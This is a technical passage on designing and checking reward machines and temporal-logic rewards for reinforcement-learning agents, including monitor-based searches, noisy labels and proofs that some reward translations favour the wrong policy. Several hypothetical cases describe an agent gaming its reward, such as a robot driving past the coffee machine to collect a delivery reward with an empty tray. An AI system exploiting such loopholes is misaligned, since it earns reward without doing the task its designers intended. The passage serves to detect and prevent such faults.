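which is 0.53 for γ = 0.9 and 5.03 for γ = 0.99. With the lower discount factor a quick delivery is still worth more, but with the higher one the robot does best never to deliver.

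Some paying loops are intentional. One of Toro Icarte and colleagues' tasks is to patrol four rooms endlessly, and another gives a simulated running robot 1,000 for every lap. Reward shaping creates harmless loops too. In their shaped version of the coffee errand, with γ = 0.9, the robot earns 0.09 for each idle step before it has coffee and 0.1 for each idle step afterwards. It even earns 0.9 or 1.0 for breaking a decoration. This looks alarming, but it is potential shaping, which adds the same amount to every return:

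| Behaviour from the start | Original return | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|
| Idle forever | 0 | 0.9 |
| Break a decoration at once | 0 | 0.9 |
| Deliver in four moves | 0.729 | 1.629 |

A search for loops that yield reward should therefore use the rewards before shaping. In the table, the original machine also gives the same return for breaking a decoration as for standing still. That doesn't affect which policy is best when delivery is possible, but a robot that hasn't learned to deliver loses nothing by breaking a decoration. Parac and colleagues' version gives −1 for failure, which ranks it below standing still, as most people would expect.

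### Coffee, decoration, office

A machine can pass all these checks and still reward the wrong run. Suppose the designer forgets the fourth rule, which ends the run if the robot steps on a decoration while carrying coffee. The software fills the gap by leaving the machine in Delivering, so the robot can step on a decoration and still earn the reward for delivering the coffee. The machine passes the checks because every case has exactly one outcome, every state is reachable and no loop gives reward.

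One can find the error by comparing the reward machine with a monitor, a second automaton built from the requirement. The monitor for "never step on a decoration" needs only two states, intact and broken. It changes to broken the first time the agent steps on a decoration and stays there.

The program runs both automata on the same labels and keeps track of the pair of states they are in. It starts from Fetching and intact, tries all eight label combinations, records each new pair along with the labels that led to it, and repeats this for the new pairs. It stops when it finds Done paired with broken, which means that a run has earned the full reward and violated the requirement. Because it tries all shorter sequences before longer ones, it returns the shortest example:

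| Labels so far | Machine state | Monitor | Reward so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | Fetching | intact | 0 |
| coffee | Delivering | intact | 0 |
| coffee, decoration | Delivering | broken | 0 |
| coffee, decoration, office | Done | broken | 1 |

Model checkers use this standard automata construction to find out whether a system can break a rule. It takes little computation here because the faulty machine and the monitor have only six reachable pairs of states. With the missing rule restored, there are four, and none combines Done with broken.

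A simpler test, adapted from Parac and colleagues' definition of a valid machine, checks where example runs end. A successful run should end in Done, a run that has failed for good should end in Failed, and an unfinished run should end in neither. The run "coffee, decoration" would expose the bug, because the faulty machine ends in Delivering instead of Failed. But someone has to think of including that run, whereas the search constructs it automatically.

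The search uses no map of the office, so it may return a sequence that can't happen there, perhaps because there are no decorations between the coffee machine and the office. That would be a false alarm for the current layout, but the sequence could become possible if someone moved a plant into that path. The advantage of searching without a map is that if the search finds no sequence, the result holds for every possible building, as long as the labels are correct.

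A second search should look for the opposite fault, a sequence that satisfies the requirement but doesn't earn the reward. If the monitor is built from the formula that uses plain "eventually", this search returns a single step on which "coffee" and "office" are both true. The designer can then decide whether that should count as a delivery.

Both searches depend on a correct monitor. If the designer derives the machine and the monitor from the same formula, and the formula omits decorations, the searches find nothing wrong. Passing both searches also doesn't guarantee a faithful reward when chance is involved, because discounting favours speed. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) describes a patrolling robot that earns more on average by attempting a shortcut, even though the attempt disables it one time in five.

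### Machines written by language models

Language models can write reward machines from a description of the task. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write the rules, the Python code for the labels and a short instruction for each state. A second model critiqued each draft, and a person could approve or correct it.

Agents trained with these machines solved three long grid puzzles on which every other method tested made no progress. In a game like Minecraft, an agent trained with a machine consistently gathered wood, stone and iron and then mined a diamond, while the same learning algorithm without the machine made almost no progress. These results show that the machines helped the agents learn. They are weaker evidence that the machines matched the tasks, because the agents also received the environment's own reward, which may have compensated for faults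 in the machines. For 1,000 other tasks, open models wrote the machines and a language model judged them. Larger models produced valid machines more reliably.

In *RM-VLM*, Parac and Ardon (2026) compared generated reward machines with expert-written ones. Each of the 12 tasks was a command, such as to collect a red, a blue and a green ball in that order without ever touching a box. Gemma-4-31B chose its own labels and wrote ten machines for each task. Of the 120 machines, 114 treated every label sequence as the expert's did. The other six were malformed, a kind of fault that a mechanical check can detect. When the researchers supplied the labels, all 120 machines were right.

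That is much better than the three quarters of formulas that general-purpose models got right in Newcomb and Ochoa's test, but these tasks were easier. Each command gives the order of events and the prohibitions almost symbol by symbol, unlike a sentence from a real software document. The comparison also needed an expert's reward machine for every task, and a designer who has one doesn't need the model's. Without an expert's machine, the searches against a monitor are the nearest substitute for this comparison.

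Parac and Ardon then trained their policies on the expert-written machines, so their training results provide no evidence about the generated ones, though they provide a good deal about labels.

### Standing near the coffee machine

In the grid, an agent standing on a coffee-machine cell has coffee by definition, but a real robot can reach the machine without getting coffee. If the labelling function outputs "coffee" whenever the robot is within a metre of the machine, the robot can drive past it, arrive at the office with an empty tray and earn the full reward. Nangue Tasse and colleagues use a one-metre rule of this kind for their simulated robot, which is reasonable there because the task is only to reach places.

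No check on the reward machine can detect this. The labels are "coffee" and then "office", so the machine ends in Done and the monitor accepts the run. The robot would probably learn to use the loophole during training because it saves time. If filling a cup takes 30 steps and γ is 0.99, a robot that stops for coffee earns only 74% as much reward as one that drives past.

Finding the fault requires scenes whose correct labels are known. They should include near misses, such as a robot beside the machine with no cup or an empty one. If the robot picks up coffee every time it comes near the machine in the recordings, they won't reveal the fault in the one-metre rule.

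A more exact definition of the label also helps. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) lets designers define labels as STL formulas over recent sensor readings. "Coffee" might then mean that the weight on the tray has stayed above 200 grams for the last three seconds, which a robot driving past would not satisfy. Because this definition is a formula, the checks for empty or contradictory formulas apply to it. It still relies on the scale, and it would accept any other object that is heavy enough, such as a 300-gram stapler.

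Another approach is to learn the labels. In *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024), the agent knows the machine and sees images and rewards, from which a neural network learns which symbol each image shows. However, several meanings may fit the same rewards. In one task, the agent must visit a pickaxe, a door and a lava cell in any order. Swapping the meanings of "pickaxe" and "door" would not change any reward, so no amount of such data can show which is which. The paper provides an algorithm that finds these ambiguities from the formula alone. A designer can run it before training to learn which symbols need human-labelled examples.

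### A sensor that is right 99% of the time

Labels can also be wrong at random. Parac and colleagues consider a coffee sensor that fires on 99% of visits to a coffee-machine cell and stays silent on 99% of visits to other cells. Only 2 of the 108 cells have a coffee machine. If the robot is equally likely to be in any cell, the probability that it is really at a coffee machine when the sensor fires is

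(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65.

So about one signal in three is false. By the same calculation, a signal for the single office cell is right only 48% of the time. A signal is more likely to be right when the robot is already heading for the right place, but a sensor's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how far to trust its signals.

Parac and colleagues therefore have the program keep a probability for each machine state. After one coffee signal, it assigns 65% to Delivering and 35% to Fetching. The reward for a step is the increase in the probability of Done minus the increase in the probability of Failed.

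Their method learns the reward machine from noisy runs during training, so it isn't a check before training, but the experiments show how much label errors matter. On the coffee errand, it did as well as a handwritten machine even when one in five signals from the coffee sensor was wrong. A method that treated every signal as correct did well with perfect sensors and much worse with noisy ones. With signals that were right 80% of the time, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, but did worse with four and far worse with five, where all five signals are right only about a third of the time.

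When the researchers made the coffee, office and decoration sensors all noisy, the learned machine outperformed the handwritten one. Their handwritten machine moves from the start to Done if "coffee" and "office" are true together. That never happens on the grid, but the sensors have a small chance of wrongly reporting it at every step. These chances add up, and the program ends the run once its estimated probability of Done or Failed passes 50%. A rule that has no effect when labels are perfect can therefore matter when they are noisy.

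In another test, trained classifiers replaced the simulated sensors. On a scale where 1 means no missed or false detections, they averaged 0.94 for coffee but only 0.59 for decorations, the label used to enforce the prohibition and the least reliable of the eight. Neither the learned nor the handwritten reward machine led to the best behaviour.

Parac and Ardon used a vision-language model, which interprets images as well as text, to label pictures of the robot's surroundings. They also tracked probabilities and added facts about the world, such as that a robot can't open a locked drawer. On 11 of their 12 tasks, agents succeeded about as often with the model's labels as with correct ones. The exception was closing a drawer and a window and locking both. Agents succeeded in 97% of attempts with correct labels, 53% with the model's labels, and 16% when the program accepted the model's labels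 as true. It was the only task that depended on recognising a closed drawer and window, which the model did least reliably.

To track the probabilities, Parac and Ardon had to measure how often the model was wrong about each label, using a small set of runs with known answers. A designer can make the same measurement before training, but has to check each label separately, because the average accuracy can be good even when a few labels, such as those for the closed drawer and window, are unreliable.

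## A reward derived from temporal logic that favoured the wrong policy

The coffee errand ends at the office, but tasks such as patrolling or running a set of traffic lights have no natural end. Designers can still write a correct LTL formula for such a task and use a program to turn it into an automaton, but they then need a rule for attaching rewards to the automaton. Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014) published one in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, with a proof that it leads to policies that satisfy the formula. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) refuted the proof in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* with two counterexamples of four cells each. In both, the formula is correct and the labels are perfect, yet the best policy under the reward can break the requirement.

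### Rewards for a run that never ends

An automaton for a finite task accepts a run if it ends in the right state. A run that never ends has no final state, so acceptance depends on which events keep recurring. In one of Sadigh and colleagues' tests, a robot on a five-by-five grid has to keep visiting regions A and B and never enter region C, which is written as "always eventually A, and always eventually B, and always not C". "Always eventually A" means that the robot visits A infinitely often, while "eventually always A" means that from some point on it is always in A.

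A Rabin automaton can express both. It has one or more pairs, each made up of a set of good steps and a set of bad steps. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, good steps occur infinitely often and bad steps only finitely often. Every LTL formula has an equivalent Rabin automaton, and standard programs can build it.

Under Sadigh and colleagues' rule, the designer takes one pair and gives a positive reward for each good step, a negative reward for each bad step and no reward for other steps. The learner then trains on the product of the environment and the automaton, as it would with a reward machine. If there are several pairs, the designer trains a separate policy for each. A graph algorithm then tests whether any of these policies satisfies the formula with probability 1.

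Sadigh and colleagues claimed that if such a policy exists, the reward for at least one pair will lead to it, provided that the discount factor is close enough to 1 and the penalty is large enough. The claim doesn't cover cases where no policy is certain to succeed, so it is weaker than saying that the reward is always faithful, but it is still false.

### Two safe places to rest

The first counterexample is a two-by-two grid. The robot starts in the top left cell, and the bottom right cell is forbidden. In every cell the robot can either rest or go. If it goes, it moves to the other cell in the same row with probability p and to the other cell in the same column with probability 1 − p. The requirement is that the robot eventually settles permanently in either the top right or the bottom left cell and never enters the forbidden one.

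The robot can succeed with probability 1 by going once, which takes it to one of the two acceptable cells, and then resting there forever.

The Rabin automaton has one pair for each resting place. For the right-hand pair, steps in the right-hand cell are good and steps in the other permitted cells are bad. Suppose the designer trains on this pair's reward and the robot's first move takes it to the lower cell. Resting there meets the requirement but incurs a penalty at every step. Leaving gives a higher expected reward, even though it takes the robot to the forbidden cell with probability p and back to the start with probability 1 − p.

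Let x be the probability that this policy ends up in the right-hand cell. It gets there immediately with probability p. Otherwise it has to return from the lower cell to the start and try again, so

x = p + (1 − p)²x, which gives x = 1/(2 − p).

By the same reasoning, the best policy for the lower cell's reward succeeds with probability 1/(1 + p). At p = 1/2, both figures are 2/3. At p = 0.9, the earlier figure is 0.91 and this one is 0.53. A larger penalty doesn't help, because it also penalises resting in an acceptable cell.

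The final test would show that both policies fail. A designer who trusted the theorem might then wrongly conclude that no policy is certain to succeed, even though going once and resting succeeds every time.

Sadigh and colleagues made a small error in the proof by assuming that a single pair must work for every run. The definition of success allows different runs to satisfy different pairs, and the policy that goes once and rests satisfies the right-hand pair in some runs and the lower pair in others. They stated this step without proving it because they thought it followed readily from the definition. Their experiments couldn't have exposed the mistake, since the automata for both the grid and a traffic network with 11,840 product states had only one pair.

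### Frequent rewards against certain success

The second counterexample needs only one pair. The robot must never enter a blue cell and must visit green cells infinitely often. It has a choice at the start:

- The safe action leads to a route on which the robot is certain to avoid the blue cell and reaches a green cell every second step.
- The risky action leads, with probability p, to a green cell where the robot can stay forever. With probability 1 − p it leads to the blue cell.

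If each visit to a green cell earns 1, the safe policy averages 0.5 per step and the risky one averages p. At p = 0.9, the risky policy earns more, although it breaks the requirement in one run out of ten. The ranking is the same with a discount factor close to 1. Hahn and colleagues also give a more extreme example with two policies. One is certain to succeed, but only one step in ten is good. The other has only good steps in half its runs and fails in the rest. The first policy is better, but it averages 0.1 per step and the second averages 0.5.

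Changing the size of the penalty has no effect here because the automaton has no bad steps to penalise. It rejects a run that enters the blue cell because no good steps are possible afterwards. A designer could add a penalty R for every step after a violation, so that the risky policy averages p − (1 − p)R. To make the safe policy better, R must exceed (p − 0.5)/(1 − p), which is 4 at p = 0.9 and 49 at p = 0.99. The penalty needed therefore depends on p, which the designer may not know.

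This time the proof fails because it assumes that the successful policy would earn a positive return from a state where the failing policy is stuck, but every policy earns zero after a violation.

The patrolling robot is the same counterexample set in an office. Hahn and colleagues put a dangling electrical wire between two of the four corner rooms. A robot that repairs the wire is disabled one time in five, but otherwise it can patrol in a loop of four legs. A robot that avoids the wire has to retrace its steps, so each round takes six legs. If the legs are equally long, the cautious robot completes 1/6 ≈ 0.17 rounds per leg, while the one that repairs the wire averages 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.2. A reward for each round therefore favours the repair.

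### An automaton that can wait before it guesses

Hahn and colleagues' repair changes both the automaton and the way it gives reward. The new automaton is a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. A Büchi automaton marks some steps as good, called accepting steps, and marks none as bad. It accepts a run if accepting steps occur infinitely often. A limit-deterministic one begins in a part with no accepting steps and at some point jumps to a second part, where its behaviour is completely fixed.

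In the resting grid, the automaton can jump to one of two parts, "right-hand cell from now on" or "lower cell from now on". After the jump, every step in the chosen cell is accepting, and leaving it means permanent failure. The learner controls the jump as an extra action. It can go once, observe which cell it has reached and then jump to the matching part, so it no longer has to commit to one cell in advance.

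An automaton that had to jump before the robot's first move, choosing between the two cells, would accept exactly the same runs, because for every successful run there is a choice that would have been right. But the learner would have to choose without knowing where the robot will land, so at p = 1/2 it would succeed at most two thirds of the time. Two logically equivalent automata can therefore produce rewards with different best policies. Hahn and colleagues use a construction that earlier work had proved free of this problem.

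Changing the automaton is not enough, because the automaton in the green-cell example is already a Büchi automaton. A fixed reward for each accepting step would still favour the risky policy.

### A small chance of being paid

The new payment rule uses a number ζ (zeta) between 0 and 1:

1. At every accepting step, the run moves to a special end state with probability 1 − ζ.
2. Reaching the end state pays 1, and nothing else pays anything.
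3. Otherwise the run continues as before, with no discounting.

A policy's expected return is then the probability that it reaches the end state. If accepting steps keep occurring forever, the probability of passing n of them without reaching the end state is ζⁿ. This approaches zero as n grows, so the run is certain to earn 1 eventually, however far apart the accepting steps are. In the green-cell example, the safe policy now has a return of 1 and the risky one a return of p, so the reward ranks them correctly.

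The remaining problem is that a failing run can have some accepting steps before it fails. If it has k of them, it earns the reward by mistake with probability 1 − ζᵏ, which is at most k(1 − ζ). Let a be the probability that a policy satisfies the formula, and let f be the average number of accepting steps before the policy settles into a set of states that it never leaves. Then

a ≤ return ≤ a + (1 − ζ)f.

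A finite product always has a best policy that takes one fixed action in each state, and there are only finitely many policies of this kind. Among them, there is therefore a gap δ between the highest probability of success and the next highest, and f has a largest value. If ζ is close enough to 1, (1 − ζ)f is less than δ even for this largest f. A policy that isn't the best by the formula then has a return below a + δ, which is at most the best policy's probability of success. The best policy's return is at least that high, so the best policy under the reward must be a best policy by the formula.

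### How close to 1 is close enough

The proof guarantees that a suitable ζ exists, but the designer still has to choose one. Suppose policy A satisfies the formula in 80% of runs and has no accepting steps in the others. Policy B satisfies it in only 70%, but has k accepting steps before each failure. A's return is 0.8 whatever the value of ζ, and B's is 0.7 + 0.3(1 − ζᵏ):

| ζ | B's return if k = 10 | B's return if k = 100 |
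|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| 0.99 | 0.729 | 0.890 |
| 0.999 | 0.703 | 0.729 |

The reward favours the wrong policy whenever B's return is above 0.8. With ζ = 0.99, it favours the right policy if B has 10 accepting steps before it fails, but the wrong one if B has 100. k and the gap between the policies are properties of the environment that the learner is supposed to discover by acting in it. For any fixed ζ below 1, a large enough k makes the reward unfaithful.

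Tasks in which some policy is certain to succeed are an exception. Any other policy's return is then below 1, so in theory every ζ makes the right policy optimal. Hahn and colleagues tested this in practice with a model they named "deferred", in which the agent chooses once, at the start, between two chains of states. One chain has accepting steps throughout but ends in states that have none, so choosing it always fails. The other has no accepting steps until the end, where they continue forever, so choosing it always succeeds.

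They trained agents with Q-learning for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps, five times for each value of ζ. When ζ was low, the agents' estimated values for the two choices were equal, so they picked at random and succeeded half the time. As ζ rose, the success rate jumped from 0.5 to 1. The estimated value of the bad chain kept falling as ζ rose further, and reached its true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

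If the bad chain has 20 accepting steps, its return is 1 − ζ²⁰. This is 0.999999 at ζ = 0.5, which a learner working from samples can't distinguish from 1. It is 0.88 at ζ = 0.9, 0.18 at 0.99 and 0.002 at 0.9999. The reward was faithful throughout, but at low values of ζ the difference in return between the right and wrong choices was too small to learn.

A very high ζ is also a problem, because it makes rewards rare. At 0.9999, a successful policy goes through 10,000 accepting steps on average before it receives a reward, so most training episodes end without one. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) fixed this in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* by giving a reward of 1 at every accepting step, whether or not the run ends there. This multiplies every policy's expected return by 1/(1 − ζ), so the ranking of policies doesn't change. The expected returns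 are the same if the run never ends and the rewards for successive accepting steps are 1, ζ, ζ² and so on, which means the discount applies only when the agent receives a reward. Ordinary discounting applies at every step, which is why it favours policies that receive rewards often.

### Later corrections

*On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues, 2024) lists a second flawed translation, from 2019, which used a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton but kept the reward and discount factor constant. Alur and colleagues note that a translation based on this kind of automaton doesn't always preserve the best policy when the discount factor is below 1.

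Xuan and colleagues mainly study a scheme that Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. In its original form, which works, the scheme gives a reward of 1 − γ_B in each accepting state and discounts by γ_B there and by γ, which is closer to 1, everywhere else. Several later papers set γ to exactly 1. A run with k accepting states then returns 1 − γ_Bᵏ, as in Hahn and colleagues' construction with γ_B in place of ζ. The reward is still fine, but the usual way of computing its values can now fail.

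Three states are enough to show this. From the start, one action leads to an accepting state and the other to a state that isn't accepting, and the agent stays forever in whichever it reaches. The value of the accepting state has to satisfy

V = 1 − γ_B + γ_B V,

so it must be 1. For the other state, which pays nothing and has no discount, the equation is V = V, and any number satisfies it. The true value is 0. But if the calculation happens to start from 2, the value stays at 2 and the wrong action looks better.

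The solution is to ensure that states from which no reward is possible have the value 0. Xuan and Wang (2024) proved in *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* that, for any given policy, the calculation converges to the right values if it starts from zero everywhere. A reviewer should check the starting values in the code, because some learning programs deliberately start from high values to encourage exploration.

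*Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (2023) states that, for any LTL formula, some reward limit and discount factor ensure that the best policy under the reward is also a best policy under the formula. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) repeats the theorem almost word for word but adds an explicit assumption. Anyone who built a reward on the earlier version should check whether their environment meets that assumption.

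*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) narrows the problem instead. The researchers point out that the discount factor a task needs is hard to estimate because it depends on the environment's unknown dynamics. They use the long-run average reward, which has no discount factor. That measure failed in the green-cell example, so they limit the requirements and environments they accept. The agent must still be able to meet the requirement no matter what it has done so far, which allows "keep visiting A" but rules out "never enter the blue cell". In the basic version, the agent must also be able to get from every state to every other. No mistake is then permanent, so a policy can't raise its average by risking permanent failure.

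Even so, the automaton may get stuck, so combining it with the environment can create dead ends that the environment alone doesn't have. Kazemi and colleagues had to design their reward machines to prevent this. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider class and proves that every LTL requirement has an optimality-preserving translation into long-run average reward if a reward machine supplies the memory.

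Choosing the numbers more carefully can't fix the original approach. Hahn, Perez and colleagues proved in *An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* that any method that attaches rewards directly to Rabin automata, without extra memory, fails for some requirements.

### Looking for counterexamples in small models

A designer who uses a published translation relies on its proof, and Sadigh and colleagues' proof went unrefuted for four years. Both counterexamples have only four cells, so searching through small models is an additional check that takes little computation.

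*Mungojerrie* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021) describes a program for such tests. The user supplies a small model, a formula or automaton, and a reward rule. The program trains a policy, and its model checker then computes the exact probability that the policy satisfies the formula. In one example, a gambler with 5 units bets up to 3 at a time at even odds. The gambler wants to reach 7 and gives up if the total falls to 1 a second time. The trained policy avoids 1 and succeeds with probability 5/7. No policy can do better, because 5/7 is the highest probability possible even without the rule about 1. The program includes Sadigh and colleagues' rule for comparison, with a warning in its documentation that the rule may lead to suboptimal policies.

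The same test can work without training. On a small model, value iteration can find the best policy under the reward. A model checker can then compute how often this policy satisfies the formula and the highest rate any policy could achieve. If the policy falls short of that rate, the reward is unfaithful.

Such a search needn't take long. Suppose there are four cells with two actions each, and every action leads either to one cell with certainty or to one of two cells with equal probability. Each of the eight cell-action pairs then has 10 possible transition rules, so there are 10⁸ models. A program that solves 10,000 of them a second would finish in under three hours, and the resting grid with p = 1/2 is one of the models it would try.

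But with even odds, the two policies in the green-cell example both average 0.5, so the search would have to include more lopsided odds to expose the fault. A value such as ζ = 0.99 is also likely to pass, because with four cells and even odds a run seldom has 100 accepting steps before it fails. A larger environment might easily allow that many. To choose ζ for a real task, the designer has to go back to the inequality in the proof and estimate how many accepting steps a policy can have before it settles and how small a difference in the probability of success still matters.

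## Why discounted reward cannot express reaching a goal eventually

The ζ construction works only if the designer picks a number that suits an environment nobody has measured yet. The same trouble affects a much simpler requirement, "reach the goal eventually", and the most common kind of reward. Suppose reaching the goal earns 1, nothing else earns anything, and γ is 0.99. A goal reached after k steps is then worth γᵏ. (In the pit grid it was γᵏ⁻¹, because the first move had no discount. The extra factor applies to every route, so it doesn't affect the ranking.)

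A robot can take either of two routes:

| Route | Chance of reaching the goal | Steps | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 95% | 10 | 0.95 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.859 |
| Long | 100% | 30 | 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.740 |

The long route meets the requirement better, but the short route has the higher return. The short route would still have the higher return if it succeeded only 82% of the time.

Raising γ to 0.999 helps in this case. The return is then 0.941 for the short route and 0.970 for the long one, which is the right order. But if the long route takes 300 steps, its return is 0.741 and the order is wrong again. Alur and colleagues proved that no reward and discount factor chosen in advance can avoid this error in every environment.

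### The stairs and the lift

Their counterexample has four states. Picture a robot on the ground floor that has to get upstairs, with two ways to try:

- The stairs take it up with probability p. Otherwise it falls and stays at the bottom for good.
- The lift, once the robot is inside, goes up with probability q at each step and otherwise stays where it is.

The lift eventually gets the robot upstairs with probability 1 for any q above zero, but if q is zero, the lift is broken and the robot waits forever.

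The proof supposes that someone has found a reward and a discount factor that work for every p and q, and derives a contradiction:

1. Let p = 1 and q = 0. The stairs always succeed and the lift never does, so the stairs must have the higher return. Call the difference ε.
2. Because of discounting, rewards in the distant future hardly count. If every reward is between 0 and 1, all the rewards from step t onwards add at most γᵗ/(1 − γ) to the return. Choose t large enough to make this less than ε/2.
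3. Now repair the lift, but make q so small that the robot is almost certainly still waiting at step t. The lift's return rises by little more than ε/2 at most, so the stairs stay ahead.
4. Lower p slightly below 1. The return for the stairs falls slightly, and they still stay ahead.

The best policy under the reward now takes the stairs and sometimes fails, although the lift would succeed every time. Alur and colleagues note that a similar proof works for requirements to avoid something forever.

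The error can be large. With a reward of 1 for arriving, γ = 0.99 and q = 0.001, the lift's return is

γ × γq / (1 − γ(1 − q)) ≈ 0.089,

while the return for the stairs is 0.99p. At p = 0.1 that is 0.099, so the robot does best to take stairs on which it falls nine times out of ten.

### Choosing the reward before knowing the odds

The proof depends on the designer fixing the reward and the discount factor before the probabilities are set. A designer who knew that p = 0.9 and q = 0.001 could set γ = 0.9999, which gives the lift a return of 0.909 and the stairs 0.900. If the lift then turned out to move ten times less often, its return would be 0.500 and the robot would choose the stairs again.

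The theorem also covers rewards that depend on everything that has happened so far, so adding memory doesn't help. Cancelling the discount would require a reward of γ⁻ᵏ for reaching the goal at step k, so that every arrival has a discounted value of exactly 1. At γ = 0.99, that reward is about 23,000 at step 1,000, and it keeps growing without limit. A reward machine can't do this because it has a finite list of rewards. If the requirement has a deadline, such as "reach the goal within 1,000 steps", a machine that counts the steps can cancel the discount exactly, so the theorem applies only to requirements with no time limit.

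The scheme with two discount factors only postpones the problem to longer waits. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* uses a version from earlier work in which the factor outside accepting states is 1 − r², where r is the reward in an accepting state. At r = 0.01, that factor is 0.9999, so a wait of 30 steps barely reduces the value of later rewards, but a wait of 10,000 steps reduces it by 63%. Alur and colleagues point out that how close to 1 the factors must be depends on the transition probabilities.

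### Learning without a discount

The simplest remedy is to drop the discount. With a reward of 1 for arriving and γ = 1, the expected return equals the probability of reaching the goal, so the reward ranks all policies correctly. But the usual proof that Q-learning finds the best policy no longer applies, because it relies on the discount to shrink the errors in the learner's estimates at every round of updates.

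Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, proved that Q-learning works without a discount if every run is bound to end. Their proof uses the expected time until a run ends in place of the discount, and the learner doesn't need to know that time. On a standard set of benchmarks, one version of their algorithm found the best value every time, with far fewer samples than an earlier method that estimated all the transition probabilities.

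The lift meets the condition whenever q is above zero. The pit grid doesn't, because the agent can bump against the outer wall forever. A designer would first have to merge any region where the agent can stay forever into a single state. In the grid, the cells that the agent can walk between would become one state, with moves only to the goal or a pit. Merging requires knowing which moves are possible, but not how likely they are.

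*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that estimates the facts needed for a guarantee, such as the smallest transition probability, and refines those estimates as it learns. The algorithm reaches the exact optimum in the limit.

### Averages over an endless run

Another way to avoid discounting is to use the long-run average reward per step. Alur and colleagues showed that this works for both reaching and avoiding, using a reward machine with only two states. For reaching a goal, the machine gives a reward of 0 per step until the robot arrives and 1 per step from then on. The long-run average is 1 if the robot arrives, whether after 1,000 steps or a million, and 0 if it never does. A policy's expected average is therefore its probability of reaching the goal, which is 0.95 for the short route and 1 for the long one. For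 avoiding a pit, the machine gives a reward of 1 per step until the robot falls in and 0 afterwards.

"Reach the goal infinitely often" is harder to express. As in the green-cell example, rewarding each visit can favour a risky policy over one that is certain to succeed, especially if the certain policy visits the goal rarely. If each visit earns a reward of 1, a robot that passes the goal once every 1,000 steps forever averages only 0.001 per step. Alur and colleagues proved that every machine that reads only the labels, and not the environment's states, has this fault. A machine with finitely many states must give more reward on average when "goal" is always true than when it never is. But if visits are rare enough, the average is almost the same as for no visits, and a risky policy can earn more.

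| Requirement | Discounted reward | Average reward, machine reads only labels | Average reward, machine also tracks the environment's states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal eventually | impossible | possible | possible |
| Never fall into a pit | impossible | possible | possible |
| Reach the goal infinitely often | impossible | impossible | possible |

"Possible" here means one reward works for all transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues left the bottom right entry open, and Le and colleagues settled it in 2024 for every LTL formula.

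### Paying for the loop

Le and colleagues' translation needs a finite list of the environment's states and actions, the labels for every conceivable transition, and the automaton built from the formula. The machine must also receive the environment's exact state at every step. The translation doesn't need the transition probabilities, or even information about which transitions are possible.

The idea is easiest to follow when the designer knows which transitions are possible. A program searches the product of the environment and the automaton for loops. A loop here is a set of states where the agent can stay forever by taking one fixed action in each state, and where doing so satisfies the formula. The machine gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent spends on such a loop. If the agent takes a different action, the machine gives no reward from then on. The robot that passes the goal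 every 1,000 steps now averages 1 instead of 0.001, because the machine rewards each step on the loop rather than each visit to the goal.

When the possible transitions are unknown, the machine records those that have occurred and looks for loops in the record. It can be wrong for a while, for instance if a loop has a rare exit that the agent hasn't yet taken. But an agent that keeps going round the loop will eventually take every real exit, with probability 1, and the machine then corrects its record. It gives mistaken rewards for only a finite number of steps, so they don't affect the long-run average.

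Under this reward, a policy's average never exceeds its probability of satisfying the formula, and the highest possible average equals the highest possible probability. A policy within one percentage point of the best average is therefore within one point of the best probability. This is useful because learners seldom find an exactly optimal policy.

The memory is necessary. Le and colleagues give the example of a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. Without memory, a car that makes one visit and then drives in circles earns the same long-run average reward as one that only drives in circles, so no reward function can distinguish them, even if the designer knows all the probabilities.

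But the memory can be enormous. With four cells, two actions and a two-state automaton, there are 8 × 2 × 4 = 64 conceivable transitions, and the record can take up to 2⁶⁴ forms, or more than 10¹⁹. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, the machine needs only about as many states as the automaton. Designers often do know this. For example, a floor plan shows where a robot can go, even if nobody knows how often its wheels slip.

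To learn from average rewards, Le and colleagues run a discounted learner repeatedly, with γ = 1 − 1/k in round k, so γ is 0.99 in round 100 and 0.9999 in round 10,000. From some round onwards, every policy it learns is optimal, but nobody can tell which round that is. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply because γ keeps changing. All this assumes finitely many states and actions, and *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* lists continuous states and actions as an open problem.

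### One failure in a million

Even a sound translation is of limited use when the best policy depends on differences too small to measure. Suppose a machine must never break down and can use either of two settings, A or B, at each step. Setting A never causes a breakdown, and B causes one with probability one in a million per step. Always using A satisfies the requirement with probability 1, while always using B satisfies it with probability 0, because a breakdown is certain over an endless run. Swapping the two failure rates changes each by only one in a million, but it makes always using A the worst policy and always using B the best.

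Testing may not reveal which setting is which. Ten thousand trials of the bad setting have a 99% chance of producing no breakdown, and it takes about three million to have a 95% chance of seeing one. The true rate could be even lower, so no number of trials fixed in advance is enough. Alur and colleagues proved a general version of this: for requirements to avoid something forever, no learning algorithm can guarantee in advance a limit on how many poor policies it will output unless it is given some information about the probabilities.

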